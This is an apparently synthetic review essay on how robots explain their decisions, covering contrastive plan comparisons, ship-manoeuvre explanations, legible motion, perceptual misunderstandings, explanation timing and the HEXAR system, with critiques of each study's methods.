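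Marfil and colleagues place the question "Why did you do this instead of that?" on the highest of three levels of causal reasoning described by Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie. The first level is seeing patterns, the second is predicting the effects of an action, and the third is imagining what would have happened otherwise. At the third level, a robot may need an internal model or a simulator to revisit what it did.

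Such a model can be learned, but the world is often too complicated for it to predict. In *Look Back*, Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) simplify the task by using a record of what happened. Their model predicts only how a different action would have changed the outcome if chance events had stayed the same. They found this model easier to learn than an ordinary predictive model when the surroundings are harder to predict than the effects of the action.

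They developed the method to train policies and did not test it as a source of explanations, but the idea could help explain decisions too. Suppose the delivery robot stopped to let someone cross the corridor, and the porter asks why it didn't keep going. The robot can use its recording of how the person walked, but it still has to predict whether the person would have stepped aside for a moving robot. It would have even less information about the short corridor, because it was not there to record anything.

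### Reporting only the differences

*Ontological Foundations for Contrastive Explanatory Narration of Robot Plans* (Olivares-Alarcos, Foix and colleagues, 2025) describes ACXON, a program that selects what a robot should say about any two plans in its records. In the paper's example, someone asks a robot for a drink. It could bring tea from the microwave in 27 seconds and six steps, or cola from the fridge in 59 seconds and eight steps.

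ACXON stores each plan as a set of short facts, such as "bringing tea has a cost of 27". To compare two plans, it deletes the facts they share, groups the rest by topic, and joins them with words such as "while". The user can choose between three levels of detail. ACXON rates a plan as better only if it has a lower cost and is both faster and shorter. Otherwise, it does not rank the plans overall. Tea is better by this rule, although the person may have wanted cola. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues suggest that the robot could use the comparison to ask the person which drink they want.

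The researchers tested ACXON on 30 pairs of plans from planning competitions. Compared with an older program that describes each plan separately, ACXON used over 40 percent fewer facts at the middle level of detail and over 70 percent fewer at the highest. This was largely inevitable, because the older program repeats whatever the plans have in common. The researchers estimated listening and reading times from word counts, and scored readability with a formula based on sentence length and a list of familiar words. Nobody read the texts as part of the test. A test with readers would probably have been worthwhile, because the sample text is ungrammatical. It begins "'bringing tea' is better plan than and is cheaper plan than 'bringing cola'". The two plans in each pair also solved different problems, whereas a fact and its foil are usually two ways of doing the same job.

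Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026), in *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, go further and report only one difference. Their program explains a system that steers a ship away from collisions while an officer supervises. The system tries many combinations of speed and course and adds up several penalties for each, including those for collision risk, breaches of the rules of navigation, and departures from the planned speed and course. It then proposes the combination with the lowest total.

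This makes the foil easy to work out, because the planner has already considered it. One foil is the ship's original route. The other is the cheapest candidate that meets a condition such as "turn to port". For each foil $\tau'$, the program picks the cost $f$ on which the proposed manoeuvre $\tau^*$ has the biggest advantage:

$$f_{\text{exp}} = \arg\max_{f}\,\bigl[f(S,\tau') - f(S,\tau^*)\bigr]$$

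$S$ is the traffic situation. Suppose a turn to starboard has a collision cost of 2 and a course cost of 3, and a turn to port has a collision cost of 9 and a course cost of 1. The starboard turn's biggest advantage is in collision risk, where its cost is lower by 9 − 2 = 7, so the program tells the officer how close the ship would come to the other vessel after each turn.

This explanation is faithful in a way that replanning is not, because the planner did compare the two manoeuvres and used the cited cost in that comparison. But the formula never selects an advantage of the foil, so the officer would not learn from this sentence that the port turn stays closer to the planned course, which might matter if the two manoeuvres were almost equally good.

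Jose and colleagues showed four traffic situations to four experienced officers, who accepted or declined each proposed manoeuvre. The officers rated the explanations as useful for supervising the system and understanding its reasoning, and they liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the explanations gave them enough information to decide. Their answers to a question about reacting quickly suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One officer hardly read the explanation in the simplest situation because the path on the map was clear enough. Another thought explanations could save time when several ships were involved.

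The study had four participants and no comparison group, so it can't show whether the explanations improved anyone's decisions. The researchers chose the foils themselves, though three of the four officers would have preferred to choose their own.

In the third situation, two ships approached head-on, and three officers declined the proposed manoeuvre. They wanted to contact the other ships and take an alternative that broke a navigation rule. The planner could not represent an agreement between ships, so its comparison left such agreements out.

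## What a physical robot adds: timing, motion and perception

The ships' officers could compare two manoeuvres on a map before they accepted one. A porter who meets the delivery robot in a corridor may have two seconds to decide whether to step aside, and will probably base the decision on how the robot is moving. An explanation that comes after those two seconds can't help the porter decide, even if it is faithful.

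### What people ask robots

Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected questions from 100 people online for *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* Each person watched four or five short videos of household robots and read two lists of chores that a robot had done while its owner was out. For each video and list, they wrote four questions they thought the robot should be able to answer. The researchers removed unclear entries and commands phrased as questions, then sorted the remaining 1,893 questions into 12 categories.

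The largest category was details of what the robot had done (21.4 percent), followed by what else it could do (12.6 percent) and how well the task had gone (10.7 percent). Why-questions were fourth (9.8 percent). People also rated how important it was for a robot to answer each of their questions. Why-questions averaged 3.58 out of 5, the second-lowest score. Questions about possible problems, such as what happens if the robot drops some clothing, averaged highest, at 4.01.

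Only 28 percent of the 190 why-questions named an alternative, for example by asking why the robot had picked an orange and not another fruit. Those questions made up about 3 percent of the whole dataset. More people asked what the robot would do in a hypothetical situation. Krarup and colleagues collected questions about plans, and most of those didn't name an expected action either.

People therefore don't usually state a foil, but Miller argues that they have one in mind even when they leave it out, so why-questions may still be contrastive. Wachowiak and colleagues accept this argument and suggest that a robot could infer the foil by checking which other fruit was on the table. Their data can't confirm that why-questions are contrastive, because they collected people's questions without asking which answers would satisfy them. They recommend collecting such answers in future.

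What people asked also depended on what they had seen. Questions about the details of the robot's actions made up 36 percent of the total after the written lists, but only 16 percent after the videos, which already showed most of those details. An owner who comes home to a tidy kitchen may need a different kind of answer from someone who watched the robot clean it.

### When people want a reason

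Most of the videos were demonstrations in which the robot succeeded, which may be why people didn't think why-questions were very important. *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* (2024) covers a wider range of situations. In its experiment, 186 people watched 16 videos of robots that succeeded, made mistakes, chose poorly, broke social norms or could not do what someone wanted. In every type of situation except normal, successful behaviour, people rated an explanation of why the robot behaved as it did among the two best responses. Apologies and requests for help suited far fewer situations.

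This fits Miller's view that people ask why when something violates their expectations. So does Wang and colleagues' finding that the more a household robot's action surprised people, the more likely they were to want an explanation. The delivery robot should probably be ready to explain an unexpected detour but say nothing about its usual route unless someone asks.

### Motion that shows where the robot is going

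A robot can make some questions unnecessary by moving in a way that people understand. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes predictable motion from legible motion. Predictable motion is what people would expect if they already knew the robot's goal. Legible motion lets people who don't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

The mathematical model assumes that people expect robots to move efficiently. The cost of a path $\xi$ depends on the square of the speed at each moment, and the predictable path is the one that reaches the goal at the lowest cost:

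$$C[\xi] = \tfrac{1}{2}\int \lVert\xi'(t)\rVert^2\,dt$$

An observer who doesn't know the goal has to work backwards from the movement so far. For each possible goal $G$, the model compares the cost of going there via the hand's current position $Q$ with the cost of going there directly from the start $S$:

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S\to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\frac{\exp\bigl(-C[\xi_{S\to Q}] - V_G(Q)\bigr)}{\exp\bigl(-V_G(S)\bigr)}\,P(G)$$

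$V_G$ is the lowest possible cost of reaching $G$ from a given point, $P(G)$ is how likely the observer thought that goal was beforehand, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The bigger the detour would be for a particular goal, the less likely that goal becomes. The legible path maximises the average probability of the robot's real goal, $G_R$, with a weight $f(t)$ that makes early moments count for more:

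$$\max_{\xi}\ \frac{\int P(G_R \mid \xi_{S\to \xi(t)})\,f(t)\,dt}{\int f(t)\,dt}$$

Suppose two cups are 40 centimetres ahead of a robot hand, one 10 centimetres to the left and the other 10 centimetres to the right. The hand has one second to reach the right-hand cup. The table shows three paths. On each, the hand moves in a straight line to the position shown and then in another to the cup. The costs use units of 10 centimetres.

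| Path to the right-hand cup | Position after a quarter of a second | Total cost | Probability the observer gives the right-hand cup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 2.5 cm right, 10 cm ahead | 8.5 | 66% |
| Early swing | 10 cm right, 10 cm ahead | 10 | 94% |
| Wild swing | 30 cm right, 10 cm ahead | 28.7 | Over 99.9% |

The straight path is the most predictable, so the early swing looks odd to someone who already knows which cup the robot is reaching for. But the swing makes the goal clear sooner to an observer who doesn't know it.

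The wild swing is even better by the formula at that moment, but people would probably disagree. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits how far a path can depart from the expected one. Changes within this limit made the robot's intention clearer to people, but larger changes confused them and made them less confident that they knew the goal.

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, 2015) tested predictable and legible motion with a real robot. Eighteen people prepared tea orders with it. The robot reached for a coloured cup, and the person had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients. When the cups were close together, people worked this out 33 percent sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion. They didn't finish the task significantly sooner, partly because some looked back at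 the robot to check their guess. When the cups were far apart, legible motion made no difference.

People also worked with a version of the robot that only avoided collisions, using paths the researchers chose because they were hard to interpret. Some participants invented reasons for these movements. One thought the robot was searching before it chose a cup, and another said it "tricked me".

### What people think a robot can see

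The researchers had fixed the order of the cups in advance, so the robot wasn't searching. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (Kopecka and Such, 2025) describes a more general version of this mistake, which Thellman and Ziemke named the perceptual belief problem: the mismatch between what a robot can perceive and understand and what people think it can.

Suppose the porter waves at the delivery robot to stop, but it drives on. The explanation "I was following my route" is true but leaves the porter thinking the robot ignored the wave. If the robot's only sensor scans the corridor at knee height, it should say so, and the porter will know to stand in front of it next time.

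Teaching people how a robot works can help them diagnose such problems. In an experiment in *Why robots should be technical* (2020), people watched three videos of interactions that went wrong and explained the errors. Across all three videos, those who received both information about the robot's architecture and a visualisation gave significantly more correct explanations than any other group.

The robot may not know why it misperceived something. Marfil and colleagues discuss robots that recreate a situation in a simulator and repeat the perception until they find the cause. The explanation depends on how well the simulator reproduces the real sensors and surroundings.

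A robot's appearance can affect what people expect it to say about its senses. Kopecka and Such showed each of 180 people in Britain a picture of one of three robots and asked how it would explain various household chores. From least to most human-like, the robots were a one-armed Toyota robot, the small humanoid Nao, and Nadine, which closely resembles a woman. The share of explanations that implied mental capacities such as knowing, wanting or perceiving was 64 percent for the Toyota robot, 72 percent for Nao and 74 percent for Nadine.

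The correlation with human-like appearance was weak (0.176), and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran. People mentioned scanning or sensors more often for the Toyota robot than for the other two. Only two of the 1,800 explanations named an alternative action, although an answer can be contrastive without naming one.

People expected these explanations, but they may not be the most useful ones. Kopecka and Such suggest that a robot could use less humanlike language when people are likely to overestimate its abilities. For example, a robot with a lifelike face but no camera should avoid saying "I saw you".

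### Choosing the moment, the length and the channel

A robot that explains itself only when asked may do so too late. Stange and Kopp warn in *Towards Robots That Meet Users' Need for Explanation* that people who can't follow a robot's decisions may suspect it of making an error or even refusing to cooperate. But explaining everything would constantly interrupt people.

Suppose an explanation is worth five points to a puzzled porter, and interrupting a porter, puzzled or not, loses one point. If the porter is puzzled with probability $p$, speaking without being asked is worth $5p - 1$ points on average. The robot should therefore speak if $p$ is above 20 percent. Estimating $p$ is harder, although research on surprise suggests that it should be higher after an unusual action.

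*Towards Probabilistic Planning of Explanations for Robot Navigation* (Halilovic, Krivic and Canal, 2024) treats explaining as an action the robot can plan, like driving or fetching. The planner earns rewards for completing tasks and for matching the listener's preferences. It represents those preferences as probabilities that the person wants text or a visual display, rich or sparse detail, a long or short explanation, and an account of one decision or of the robot's overall behaviour.

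In an example from Halilovic and colleagues, a robot librarian brings a visitor a book late and explains why. The visitor prefers text with a probability of 0.6, but the robot chooses a visual explanation because the program draws preferences at random according to their probabilities. The researchers argue that occasional mistakes make the model more realistic, but a robot that doesn't learn from the visitor's reaction gains nothing from choosing the less likely preference. The explanation is also, oddly, long but poor in detail, because the program chooses length and detail separately. The researchers made up the probabilities and did not test the method on people.

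### Showing reasons in the scene

A visual explanation can appear on the objects it concerns, so that people don't have to match words to their surroundings. In *Immersive Explainability*, de Heuvel, Müller and colleagues (2025) tried this in virtual reality with a simulated robot that had learned to drive around obstacles. The robot measured distances with lidar, which uses laser beams. The program calculated how much a small change in each distance would alter the robot's forward speed, and drew thicker outlines around objects with more influence on that speed.

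Twenty-four people watched the robot drive for three seconds and then ranked five objects by their influence on it. Their rankings agreed better with the program's when they saw the outlines. Average agreement rose from 0.42 to 0.52, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so the share of pairs in the same order as the program's rose from roughly 71 to 76 percent. Showing the laser beams did not significantly improve the rankings, but people found this display more plausible. Neither display significantly affected their answers about trust.

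The improvement in the rankings mostly shows that people could read the outlines, because the correct order came from the same scores as the outlines. The program also rescaled the scores so that the strongest influence was always 1, even if nothing nearby had much effect. And it explained only the robot's forward speed, not why it had turned.

Afterwards, people described the rules they thought the robot followed. Almost all of them referred to the arrangement of objects rather than to what the robot could sense or do. This suggests that the perceptual belief problem remained even after they had seen the laser beams.

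### Sending the question to the right part of the robot

When a user asks a robot "Why didn't you bring my coffee?", the reason could be a bad plan, a blocked route or a person who refused to help. HEXAR, a system that Love and colleagues built for a home-assistance robot, first checks whether the latest plan was invalid or one of its steps failed. If so, it sends the question to the explainer for the part of the robot where the problem occurred. Otherwise, a language model chooses the explainer that best fits the question.

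One explainer gives a language model a robot's navigation logs, and another uses a causal model to work out what would have let a robot get help from someone. A third identifies the ingredient that most influenced a pizza recommendation.

Love and colleagues created 20 situations on a real robot in a studio flat. Each situation had three versions of the task and three questions per version, making 180 tests. They compared HEXAR with a system that ran all five explainers and combined their answers, and with a single language model that received all the logs.

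| | HEXAR | All five explainers | Single language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named the root cause | 97% | 92% | 73% |
| Included something false | 7% | 32% | 28% |
| Accurate overall | 93% | 67% | 66% |
| Average time | 1.7 seconds | 10.1 seconds | 7.9 seconds |

When the robot could not drive because it was plugged into its charger, HEXAR's explanation gave that as the reason. The system that used all five explainers also mentioned the charger, but its answer was worse because the extra information included a false claim that the plan had been faulty. It took eight seconds longer, which would matter to someone waiting in a corridor.

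HEXAR chose the right explainer in 179 of 180 tests, but the choice was fairly easy. The researchers usually caused a problem by changing a setting, adding an obstacle or inserting a bad plan, so most cases had one main cause in one part of the robot. Problems caused by several parts working badly together would be harder. The language model was small enough to run on a consumer graphics card, and a stronger one might make better use of the full logs. Three of the researchers scored the answers without knowing which system had produced them, but no users took part.

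The approach also needs a robot with separate parts. If one neural network handles both perception and movement, the question can't be sent to a more specific part.

### When the body cannot carry out the foil

If someone asks why a robot didn't hand over a cup, the right answer depends on whether it could have. If handing over the cup was possible but would have taken longer, the robot can compare that plan with the one it chose. If the cup was out of reach, the robot has no alternative plan to compare, so it should state the limit and what would help: "The cup is five centimetres beyond my reach. Please push it towards me."

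*Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* (2020) reports a study in which 372 people watched a video of a robot failing to hand over a cup. They were not told that the cup was slightly out of the robot's reach. The researchers varied how the robot moved and whether it shook its head, but people wanted an explanation in every version. When the robot shook its head without moving its arm, they wanted to know why it had disobeyed, so some had apparently mistaken a physical limit for a refusal.

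The type of limit matters too. The videos listed in *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses* (Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues, 2024) include one about grasp height and one about a broken wrist. Someone can move an object to a better height, but a broken wrist needs repair. An apology gives people neither piece of information. In a study of robot navigation, *Influence of different explanation types on robot related human factors* (2024), people generally rated explanations based on constraints highly and apologetic ones poorly.

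The delivery robot should therefore give a reason when it says "I can't". If it says only that it can't use the short corridor, the porter may assume that it doesn't fit through the door and never find out about the mistake in the map.

### Watching a robot and working beside one

Most of this evidence comes from people who were not in the same room as a robot.

| Study | What people encountered | Number of people |
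|---|---|---|
| Wachowiak and colleagues | Videos and written lists | 100 |
| *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?* | Videos | 186 |
| *Reasons People Want Explanations After Unrecoverable Pre-Handover Failures* | Videos | 372 |
| Kopecka and Such | Pictures | 180 |
| de Heuvel and colleagues | A simulated robot in virtual reality | 24 |
| Dragan and colleagues | A real robot | 18 |
| Love and colleagues | None took part, but the robot was real | 0 |

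The tea experiment shows why this could matter. People who worked with the robot tended to rate its legible motion as more predictable than the motion designed to be predictable. But when Dragan and colleagues then asked 16 people online to imagine how the robot would move and choose the video that matched, participants chose the predictable motion about 70 percent of the time.

Dragan and colleagues think the people in the room found the legible motion easier to work with and so came to see it as natural. The online group did not have to work out the robot's goal. The task and the setting both changed, so the comparison can't show that physical presence alone made the difference. But people who watch a video are usually spectators, so their ratings may be a poor guide to what helps someone work with a robot.

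Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 86 studies of robots that use language models, including both physical robots and simulated ones in virtual reality. Love, Andriella and Alenyà, in *What Would I Do If...?*, point out that most research on robot explanations takes place in controlled settings, often with explanations that researchers selected by hand. They tried out a robot that generated counterfactual explanations in real time outside such a setting.

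Short studies also can't show how people's questions change as they get to know a robot. Wachowiak and colleagues suspect that people first ask what it can do and later ask about departures from its normal behaviour. A porter who has worked with the delivery robot for a year probably won't ask whether it can carry parcels, but will notice if it takes a different corridor one evening.
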